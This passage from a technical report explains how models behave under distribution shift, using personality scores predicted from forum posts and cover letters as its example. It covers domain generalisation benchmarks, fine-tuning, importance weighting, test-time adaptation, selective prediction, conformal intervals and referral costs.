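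| Method | All datasets, tuned on training domains | All datasets, tuned on test domain | Colored MNIST, tuned on training domains | Colored MNIST, tuned on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 61.2% |

No method beat ordinary training by a meaningful margin on average. Ordinary training also outperformed the best earlier published results on four standard datasets. The researchers attribute this mainly to a larger network, varied distortions of the training images and careful tuning. On Colored MNIST, IRM had an advantage of nearly 12 points with tuning on the test domain. The advantage disappeared without that tuning, because settings that make a model ignore colour perform worse in the training domains.

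Two large studies from 2026 tested whether this still holds. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared eight newer methods with ordinary training on tasks that combine signals such as video, sound and text. They conclude that the newer methods offer only marginal improvements, but their results look more mixed. The best method beat ordinary training by 1 percentage point at classifying sentiment (66.6% against 65.6%) and by 8 at diagnosing motor faults (78.2% against 69.9%).

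The training method MOOSA had a higher average accuracy than ordinary training in all ten comparisons that used several training domains. It gives the model extra tasks, such as reconstructing one kind of signal from another, so it can't be applied directly to text alone. It also did not improve predictions of numerical sentiment scores, with a mean absolute error of 1.43, against 1.42 for ordinary training. Other methods were less consistent. For example, MBCD was the best at recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, but the worst at recognising motor faults.

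Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, ran more than 410,000 experiments on recognising activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors. They compared twelve alternatives with the ordinary training objective. Only ERM++, an improved version of ordinary training, beat it in more than half of the runs. Group DRO beat it in 39.9% of runs and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average.

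Combinations worked better, and the best ones changed both the network's architecture and its training objective. They gained 2.9 points on data from a new collection and 4.9 points with the phone in a new position on the body. These figures are somewhat inflated because Napoli and Borin ranked the combinations by their accuracy in the test domains. They also found that developers lose much of the possible gain because they don't know when to stop training. For combinations of three changes, stopping at the point of highest accuracy in the training domains achieved only 53% of the possible gain on new collections and 26% in new positions.

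DomainBed's finding still largely holds, with some qualification. Some methods improve accuracy on some tasks, but a developer without data from the new domain cannot reliably tell which method will work there.

### Broad pretraining

Pretraining on a large and varied collection has improved accuracy on some of these tests more than any special objective. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) tested predictors that use the internal representations of large pretrained image models. On PACS, the dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the best averaged 98.6% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for ordinary training in DomainBed. The paper's own method, which also gives the predictor information about each image's domain, added little accuracy for the largest models.

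Part of this improvement may come from sketches and cartoons in the pretraining data, as with CLIP. A model can't learn a relation from pretraining if the data doesn't contain it. The Swedish model learned a lot about Swedish from pretraining on Wikipedia and forum text, but nothing about how applicants answer personality questionnaires.

### How fine-tuning can damage a pretrained model

Fine-tuning can make a pretrained model more accurate on the training domain but less accurate on others. Suppose a pretrained network computes the feature a·x₁ + b·x₂, with a = b = 1, where x₁ counts casual signs of extraversion and x₂ counts formal ones. A new final layer multiplies this feature by v to predict an extraversion score. The correct score is x₁ + x₂, so the model is ideal when v = 1 and a and b are unchanged.

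The training texts are all casual, so x₂ is always zero. If v starts at 0 and the developers fine-tune everything in small steps, v and a change until their product is 1, at about v = 0.79 and a = 1.27. Casual texts then get the right score. But b, the other part of the representation, stays at 1 because no training text involved it, so a formal text gets only 0.79 of the score it should.

Training only the final layer, known as linear probing, avoids this. It gives v = 1 and works for both kinds of text, but it can't improve a poor representation. A compromise is to train the final layer first and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, the error is already zero when fine-tuning begins, so the weights don't change.

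In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the final layer. Across ten image datasets, full fine-tuning was on average 2 percentage points more accurate in-distribution but 7 points less accurate out-of-distribution. Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning beat full fine-tuning alone by 1 point in-distribution and 10 points out-of-distribution. If the original model can already do the task, averaging its weights with those of the fine-tuned model can also reduce the loss of accuracy.

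### A causal model tested on new groups of people

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention*, tried to stop a personality model from using age, gender and ethnicity as shortcuts. Their model, DCAN, uses video, sound and a transcript. The principle behind its first component is a formula from causal inference:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, c) · P(c), summed over the demographic groups c.

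Suppose 80% of gentle-voiced women and 40% of gentle-voiced men are highly agreeable, and 90% of the gentle-voiced people in the training data are women. An ordinary model gives a gentle-voiced person a 76% probability of being highly agreeable. If women make up half of the whole data set, the formula gives 60%, because it weights each group by its share of the whole data set rather than its share of gentle-voiced people. DCAN approximates this calculation with a stored average representation for each demographic group. A second component is meant to correct for unrecorded influences, such as mood.

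The main dataset consists of short YouTube clips labelled with traits as judged by observers. Accuracy is one minus the mean absolute error, on a scale from 0 to 1. When trained on the most common age group and tested on a rarer one, DCAN scored 0.937, against 0.919 for an earlier model called PMGRT. When trained on white people and tested on Asian people, it scored 0.932 against 0.919. In the gender test on these clips, it scored 0.933 against 0.914, but this test was easier because the training data included both men and women. On another dataset, of student videos with Myers-Briggs labels, DCAN scored 0.939 against 0.906 when trained only on males and tested on females.

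A high score on these tests doesn't mean that a model predicts traits well. On the standard test of YouTube clips, a version of DCAN restricted to the transcript scored 0.879 while explaining only 7% of the variation in traits. The full model explained 54.5% (R² = 0.545), the same as without its two causal components, although they did raise the correlation from 0.71 to 0.74. DCAN and PMGRT also differ in other ways, so the causal components may not be the reason for DCAN's lead on new groups. All the tests kept the same kind of recording and label, so they provide little evidence about moving a text model from forum posts to cover letters.

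### Weighting the training examples

If developers have unlabelled inputs from the new domain, they can give more weight to the training examples that resemble them. Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by:

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_train(x)

Under pure covariate shift, the average training loss estimates the expected error in the new domain if each example is weighted by the density of its input in the new domain divided by its density in the training data. The two densities are hard to estimate separately, so a common approach is to train a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. With equal numbers from each set, a training text that the classifier assigns to the new domain with a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

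Take 1,000 training texts, of which 900 are casual and 100 formal, and a new domain where 20% of texts are casual and 80% formal. Each casual text gets a weight of 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 and each formal one a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8. The 100 formal texts now carry 80% of the total weight, so the model depends heavily on a small sample. The effective sample size measures this:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / 6,444 ≈ 155

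The weighted data are about as informative as 155 texts from the new domain. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) recommends monitoring this effective sample size and limiting extreme weights. Clipping limits them with a cap. A cap of 3 raises the effective sample size to 265 but reduces the formal texts' share of the weight to 60%. Tempering shrinks them, for example by taking the square root of every weight, which raises the effective sample size to 500 and reduces the formal texts' share to 40%. Both methods make the estimate more stable by correcting less of the shift.

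In *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) proved that, in the limit of large samples, describing the inputs with more features never increases the effective sample size. If texts also differed in a second, independent feature with the same shift, the effective sample size would fall from 155 to 24, and with a third to about 4. They therefore recommend selecting or combining features before calculating the weights. But dropping a feature that affects the answer can turn covariate shift into concept shift.

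### When weighting makes a difference

Weighting matters most when a model is too simple to be right everywhere. Suppose the correct score is 0 for every casual text and 1 for every formal one, but the model can only give all texts the same score. Ordinary training gives 0.1, the average in the training data, while weighting gives 0.8, the average in the new domain, and cuts the average squared error there from 0.65 to 0.16. A model that can score the two kinds of text differently learns 0 and 1 with or without weights, so weighting only adds instability.

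*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to kernel ridge regression, a flexible family of models. With enough data, the unweighted model approaches the family's best approximation for the training domain, and the weighted model approaches the best one for the new domain. These approximations are the same if the family contains the true relation.

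Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights influence a deep network early in training, but that their effect fades once the network can separate the training examples by class. When the loss on every example is close to zero, multiplying some losses by 8 and others by 0.22 changes very little. Penalising large network weights restored some of the effect, but there is no obvious way to choose the penalty's strength. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small follow-up with image networks, reached the same conclusion.

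### When there is nothing to weight

If the training data contain no formal texts, p_train(x) is zero for them, so their weight is undefined and there is no training loss on them to multiply.

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, explain that when some new inputs have no counterpart in training, the data can only give a range for the model's error rate. If 30% of the new inputs have no counterpart and the model is wrong on 10% of the rest, its overall error rate is between 7% and 37%. Narrowing that range requires an assumption, such as that the correct answer changes only gradually as the input changes.

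Chen and colleagues also show why sequences are especially difficult. The weight of a whole sequence is the product of the weights of its steps. If the steps are independent and the average squared weight of each is 1.1, which is a mild shift, the average squared weight of a 50-step sequence is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. A thousand such sequences would have an effective sample size of less than 9. Words in real text aren't independent, but this compounding probably explains why weighting texts by their exact wording is unworkable and why broad features such as formality are more practical.

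### Adapting during use

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is in use, based on the unlabelled inputs it receives. A simple version updates the averages and standard deviations that many networks use to put their internal features on a common scale. Suppose a feature that reflects enthusiasm averages 5 on forum posts but 2 on cover letters, because letters are more restrained. Subtracting 2 instead of 5 corrects for the difference in style. But if a batch of letters comes from unusually enthusiastic applicants and averages 4, subtracting 4 removes a real difference between them and other applicants.

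Another version, for classifiers, adjusts the network to reduce the entropy of its predictions, which makes them more certain. This assumes that the predictions are mostly right. With two classes, reducing the entropy always moves the logit further from zero, whichever class is correct. The confidence of a wrong answer can rise from 0.60 to 0.90, and the changed network then processes the next input. In the extreme case, the network gives every input the same class with complete certainty, which has the lowest possible entropy.

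Developers can limit the harm from adapting a network by updating only a few parameters, skipping very uncertain inputs, and regularly restoring the original network. It also helps to keep checking accuracy on labelled examples from the old domain, although this can't reveal errors that occur only in the new one. Developers can't use entropy reduction on a model that outputs a single trait score.

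### Correcting personality scores afterwards

A company that buys access to a personality model usually can't retrain it. Yakut Kılıç and Pan (2016), in *Cross-Domain Error Correction in Personality Prediction*, proposed a correction that needs only the model's output. They had noticed that predicted scores were distributed differently for Twitter and for Quora, a question-and-answer site, even though the texts came from the same people. Their method shifts and stretches the scores from each domain to match the average and spread of questionnaire results from more than 20,000 people:

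corrected score = μ_G + σ_G · (score − μ_S) / σ_S

Here μ_S and σ_S are the average and standard deviation of the predictions in the new domain, and μ_G and σ_G are those of the questionnaire scores. If the predictions for cover letters average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the questionnaire scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.8, a prediction of 2.5 becomes 3.8. For people with texts from several domains, the method takes a weighted average of the corrected scores. The correction lowered the average squared error by 23% to 30%, depending on the dataset.

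This correction can remove a constant offset, such as scores that are always 1 point too high, and fix a spread that is too wide or too narrow. It can't change how the model ranks people within one domain, so their predicted scores correlate with their true scores no better than before. It also doesn't fix errors that affect only some writers, such as mistaking a calm person's political anger for instability. It can even introduce an error: if job applicants really are more conscientious than the people in the survey, it wrongly lowers their average.

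Squared error can therefore fall a lot even if the model gets no better at telling people apart. On the Swedish cover letters, the average squared error for agreeableness was 1.44, and the variance of the true scores was about 0.26. Giving the predictions the same average and spread as the true scores would have cut the error to about 0.52, even if the model had ranked the letter writers at random.

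Corrected scores have the lowest squared error when they are less spread out than people's actual scores. If the two sets of scores have the same average and spread, R² is 2r − 1, where r is the correlation between them. R² is then negative whenever r is below 0.5, as it is for nearly all credible predictions of self-reported traits. For r = 0.33, R² would be −0.34. Multiplying each corrected score's distance from the average by r would raise R² to r², or 0.11.

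Choosing that multiplier requires an estimate of r, which requires labelled examples from the new domain. A few dozen cover letters with questionnaire scores are enough to roughly estimate a constant offset, but estimating r takes more. An estimate of 0.33 from 100 letters is compatible with a true value from 0.14 to 0.49. Improving the ranking requires training the model on labelled letters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly argue that the easiest solution for someone who wants to classify cartoons is to collect and label a small set of them.

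## What should a system do with an unfamiliar input?

A system can answer with a wider error range, decline to answer, pass the case to a person or a slower method, or hold it until developers have labelled similar cases and retrained the model. The best choice depends on how serious a mistake would be, what drawbacks the alternative has, and how much anyone knows about the model's errors on inputs of that kind.

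| Response | What it costs | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with a wider error range | The range may be too wide to use, or still too narrow | Labelled cases show how large the errors are, and a rough answer is useful |
| Decline | The user gets nothing, even when the model would have been right | Mistakes are expensive and having no answer is safe |
| Pass the case on | Time or money for every case, including false alarms | The person or slower method is clearly more accurate |
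| Collect labels and retrain | Delay, labelling work and possible harm to accuracy in the old domain | Many more inputs of the same kind are coming |

### Risk and coverage

Selective prediction lets a model decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. The model answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk–coverage curve shows the risk at each level of coverage.

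Suppose a classifier judges whether each of ten texts was written by an extravert. When its answers are sorted from most to least confident, the fifth, eighth and ninth are wrong and the rest are right.

| Texts answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

A user who accepts a risk of up to 15% should let the classifier answer seven texts. If the three mistakes had had the lowest confidence scores, the classifier could have answered eight texts with only one mistake.

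The threshold can also be based on how heavily mistakes are penalised. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) give a correct answer 1 − τ points, a wrong one −τ and no answer 0. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ, which simplifies to p − τ. Answering therefore scores better on average than abstaining when p is above τ. At τ = 0.85, one mistake cancels out nearly six correct answers. But the rule assumes that p is known, and a model's confidence can be a poor estimate of it.

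### Confidence learned on familiar questions

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a BERT model to find answers in Wikipedia passages. They tested it on questions, half from the same source and half from one of five other collections, such as questions about news articles. When the model's confidence was 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions but only 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones. A system that answered whenever confidence passed a single threshold therefore gave too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions, wherever the threshold was set.

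The researchers added a calibrator, a separate small model that predicts whether an answer is correct. It used the five highest answer probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. They trained it on familiar questions plus one collection of unfamiliar ones, and tested it with a different unfamiliar collection. With accuracy on answered questions held at 80%, the system could answer 48% of questions using the original confidence score and 56% using the calibrator. A calibrator trained only on familiar questions reached 54%. Ranking every correct answer above every incorrect one would have allowed 75%, so the calibrator achieved less than a third of the possible gain.

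The calibrator helped most when its unfamiliar training questions resembled those in the test. It had almost no advantage when all the test questions came from one source. Confidence ranked answers reasonably well within a source, but the same confidence value corresponded to different levels of accuracy in different sources. Declining every unfamiliar question would have been too cautious, because the model was right on 40–48% of the questions in four of the five collections.

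### Newer language models

Terven and colleagues compared two ways of filtering answers from Qwen3-14B, an open language model. The simpler filter used the model's own probability that its proposed answer was true, adjusted on 500 labelled examples, and the other was a selector trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. On new questions from the collection used for training, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20% to 31% and lowered the error rate from 23% to 14.5%. On a second collection it still beat the simpler filter but scored worse than declining every question, which shows that a component trained to decide when to decline can itself fail out of distribution.

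How well self-checking works also depends on the questions. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a smaller Qwen model assessed its own answers, and only the 80% rated most reliable were kept. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, 27% of the kept answers were wrong, compared with 37% when answers were ranked by the average likelihood of their words. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, self-checking reduced the error rate only from 44% to 39.5%, and ranking by total likelihood did better, at 37.5%.

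In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) set thresholds meant to keep the error rate below 10%, with a statistical guarantee for inputs like the calibration data. They tested two small Qwen models on nine shifted datasets, with three training runs each. Using the highest option probability as the score, the error rate exceeded 10% in 15 of 27 tests with the smaller model and 5 of 27 with the larger. A learned score reduced these counts to 5 and 3. On two datasets with many unfamiliar options, even the most confident 5% of the smaller model's decisions were wrong 30–60% of the time, so no threshold could have kept errors below 10% while accepting a useful share of decisions. Distance from the training data predicted errors barely better than chance.

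Stricter targets require more labelled cases. To show with 90% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, a system needs at least 45 answered cases with no mistakes, or 77 with one. At that target, Saeed and colleagues' main method found no acceptable threshold in most runs and declined to answer almost every case.

Larger models can be much better at stating their confidence. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. The Brier score is the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access (0.105), but five models did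 worse than guessing. Developers therefore need to test stated confidence for each model and task before relying on it.

### Split conformal prediction

For a model that predicts a number, a system can report an interval instead of declining. Split conformal prediction sets the width of the interval from the model's errors on labelled cases that it did not train on. For a 90% target, the steps are:

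1. Train the model f on one part of the labelled data.
2. Calculate the absolute error |y − f(x)| for each of n other labelled cases, called the calibration set.
3. Sort the errors and take the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 errors, this is the 90th smallest. Call it q.
4. For a new input x, report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

If q is 0.8 and the model predicts an extraversion score of 1.2, the interval runs from 0.4 to 2.0.

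The method assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally probable. The new case's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest, and if it is, it can't exceed q. The argument works for any model, however inaccurate. It requires at least nine calibration cases, because with eight, q would have to be the ninth smallest calibration error, which doesn't exist.

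The 90% target is an average over all cases. The intervals could contain the correct score for 95% of calm writers and only 70% of angry ones and still meet the target, if calm writers are common enough.

Under distribution shift, the new error is no longer equally likely to take each rank. Suppose errors on forum posts follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, so q is about 0.82. If errors on cover letters are twice as spread out, the same interval contains only 59% of the correct scores.

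Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, demonstrated the problem with measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. Prediction intervals meant to contain the measured noise level 90% of the time did so on ordinary test data. The share fell to 82% when the researchers resampled the test cases to favour certain inputs, even though the relationship between inputs and noise stayed the same.

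### Weighting the calibration errors

Tibshirani and colleagues correct for covariate shift by giving each calibration error the importance weight of its input, so errors on inputs typical of the new domain count for more. They also add an infinitely large error, which gets the new input's own weight. The half-width q is then the smallest error for which errors of that size or less carry at least 90% of the total weight.

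Suppose a calibration set of 99 posts has 90 casual posts with a weight of 0.22 each and 9 formal posts with a weight of 8 each. The casual posts contribute about 20, the formal posts 72 and a new formal text 8, for a total of about 100. If the largest errors are all on formal posts, adding up the weights from the smallest error upwards reaches 90 only at the largest error, so q depends on a single post. With only six formal posts among the 99, the new text would carry more than 10% of the weight. No finite error could then reach 90%, so the interval would be infinite, which amounts to declining to answer.

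The method requires these weights, at least up to a constant factor. On the wing data, exact weights restored coverage to 90.8%, and weights that a classifier estimated from unlabelled inputs gave 91.0%. Weighting made the results vary more between repetitions because it reduces the effective sample size.

The guarantee also requires that the relation between inputs and answers stays the same and that the calibration data could contain every kind of new input. *KMM-CP* (2026), a newer method that estimates the weights differently, assumes the same conditions. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes related methods for label shift and for other data that are not exchangeable.

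### Intervals beyond the training data

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. The target coverage was 95%, meaning that 95% of the intervals should contain the correct answer. Under the mild shift, the new inputs overlapped with the training data. The severe shift included concrete older than any in the training data and readings from an air sensor's first winter. The table gives averages over the datasets.

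| Test data | Coverage of the 11 methods that always answer | Coverage of the weighted method when it answers | Cases the weighted method declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 81–96% | 96% | 5% |
| Mild shift | 81–94% | 95% | 22% |
| Severe shift | 40–75% | 88% | 85% |

Some intervals were too narrow. Models built from decision trees and trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing gave the same heating estimate for buildings with 40% glazing as for those with 25%. Their intervals contained only 2–4% of the correct values. Other intervals were too wide to be useful. In one case, a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, produced intervals that contained every correct answer but were twice as wide as the whole range of answers.

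On the five datasets where new inputs lay outside the training range, the weighted method declined to answer in 98% of cases. That was reasonable, since the calibration data contained no evidence about those cases. But the answers it did give could still be unreliable. For old concrete, it answered in only 3% of cases, and its intervals missed the true value in a third of those.

Concept shift is harder to notice. The air sensor's winter readings mostly stayed within their earlier ranges, but their relation to the true carbon monoxide level changed. The Gaussian process's intervals, meant to contain 95% of the true levels, contained only 69–74% in each month from December to March. Weighting by inputs can't correct for a changed relation. But across the benchmark, coverage fell most where prediction errors grew most, so even a few labelled cases from a new domain can give a useful warning.

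### Passing cases on and retraining

When a system declines to make a prediction, someone still has to decide what happens to the case. Lawal and colleagues recommend planning for this, for example with a cautious default, human review or a new measurement.

Referral is worthwhile if the expected saving from fewer mistakes exceeds its cost:

(reviewer's accuracy − model's accuracy) × cost of a mistake > cost of referral

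If a mistake costs 50 euros, a review costs 5, and the model is right 70% of the time and the reviewer 90%, referring a case to the reviewer saves an expected 10 euros in mistakes. If the reviewer is right only 75% of the time, referral saves 2.50 euros, which is less than the review costs. This calculation should use the model's accuracy on the referred cases, many of which may be familiar inputs flagged by mistake if unfamiliar ones are rare. Falling back on another method too often can also remove the reason for using a model. Thümmler and Kuroda's simulation sent at least 96.8% of cells back to the exact calculation and ran slower than it would have without the network.

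If the same kind of input will keep arriving, labelling some examples and retraining is usually better than declining indefinitely. Kamath and colleagues found that labelled questions from the actual new source helped more when added to the main model's training data than when used to train a calibrator. Retraining can damage older abilities, so Saeed and colleagues accepted an update only if it gave a statistically significant improvement on held-out new cases and lost no more than 5 percentage points on old ones. This rule worked well with their smaller model, but with the larger one it left final accuracy 0.4–1.4 points below that of simpler retraining methods.

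### First checks for a personality score

Suppose a recruiter wants extraversion scores from cover letters, and the available model was trained on forum posts. The model will return a number for every letter, so the following checks should come before anyone uses one:

1. **The text.** Is it in the right language, of a length the model can handle, and the applicant's own work?
2. **The meaning of the score.** If the training labels were strangers' impressions, intervals calibrated on them don't apply to questionnaire scores.
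3. **The predictions.** Nearly identical scores for all the letters suggest that the model has drifted towards a constant. A different average from the forum's could be an offset or a real difference between the groups.
4. **The inputs.** If a detector easily separates the letters from the forum posts, the model's errors on forum posts are a poor guide to its errors on letters. If it can't separate them, concept shift is still possible.

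A recruiter might also ask a general language model to rate its confidence in its scores. Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, tested this with GPT-4o on student essays and tweets. On the tweets, its average confidence was highest for extraversion and openness, at about 0.8 out of 1, but these were the traits on which it ranked people worst, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.03. On the essays, higher confidence went with higher trait scores, not smaller errors. When the researchers gave GPT-4o fewer tweets, the correlations fell towards zero while its confidence stayed fairly high. Newer models' confidence ratings are more reliable on multiple-choice questions, but that doesn't show that they are reliable for trait scores.

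Human review is less helpful here than in many other tasks, because a recruiter who reads the same letter can give only another outside impression of the applicant. A questionnaire is slower but measures self-reported personality directly, and once the applicant has filled one in, the model's prediction is unnecessary.

### How many labelled letters a local test needs

The first checks cannot establish accuracy. Doing so requires letters from people who have also filled in the questionnaire, and the number of letters needed depends on the purpose.

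| Purpose | Labelled letters |
|---|---|
| Calculate any 90% conformal interval | 9 |
| Estimate a constant offset to within about 0.4 points, if errors have a standard deviation of 1 | 25 |
| Get a 90% interval whose real coverage is probably between 85% and 94% | 99 |
| Measure a correlation of about 0.3 to within 0.1 | About 320 |

The letters should be a random sample of those the system will score. Each writer's texts should all stay in the same set. Lawal and colleagues found that calibrating on engines the model had trained on made intervals too narrow, which reduced coverage on new engines by 2–6 percentage points.

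People's opinions of whether their profile seems right can't replace a test. In the study by Matšenas and colleagues, the 33 participants rated the language model's profiles as accurate as the questionnaire's, at about 4 out of 5, even though the two methods gave significantly different average scores for agreeableness and extraversion.

### When the interval is too wide to use

A prediction interval that reflects a model's actual error may be so wide that it leaves almost nothing to report about an individual. Piastra and Catellani's trait scores run from −0.5 to 0.5. For extraversion in the student essays, GPT-4o's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) was 0.265. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval would be the predicted score plus or minus 0.44, which covers 87% of the scale.

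The students' own scores had a standard deviation of only 0.20, so guessing the group average for every student would give a narrower interval of ±0.33. Correcting the level and spread of GPT-4o's predictions would help, but with a correlation of 0.28 the interval would still be ±0.32. Halving the interval would take a correlation of about 0.87, far higher than any that Novikov and colleagues found credible for self-reports.

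With an interval this wide, the system should decline to score individual applicants. An average over many letters could still be informative because random errors partly cancel out, but a constant offset would remain. GPT-4o overestimated the essay writers' neuroticism by 0.39 on average, and more essays would not have reduced that error.
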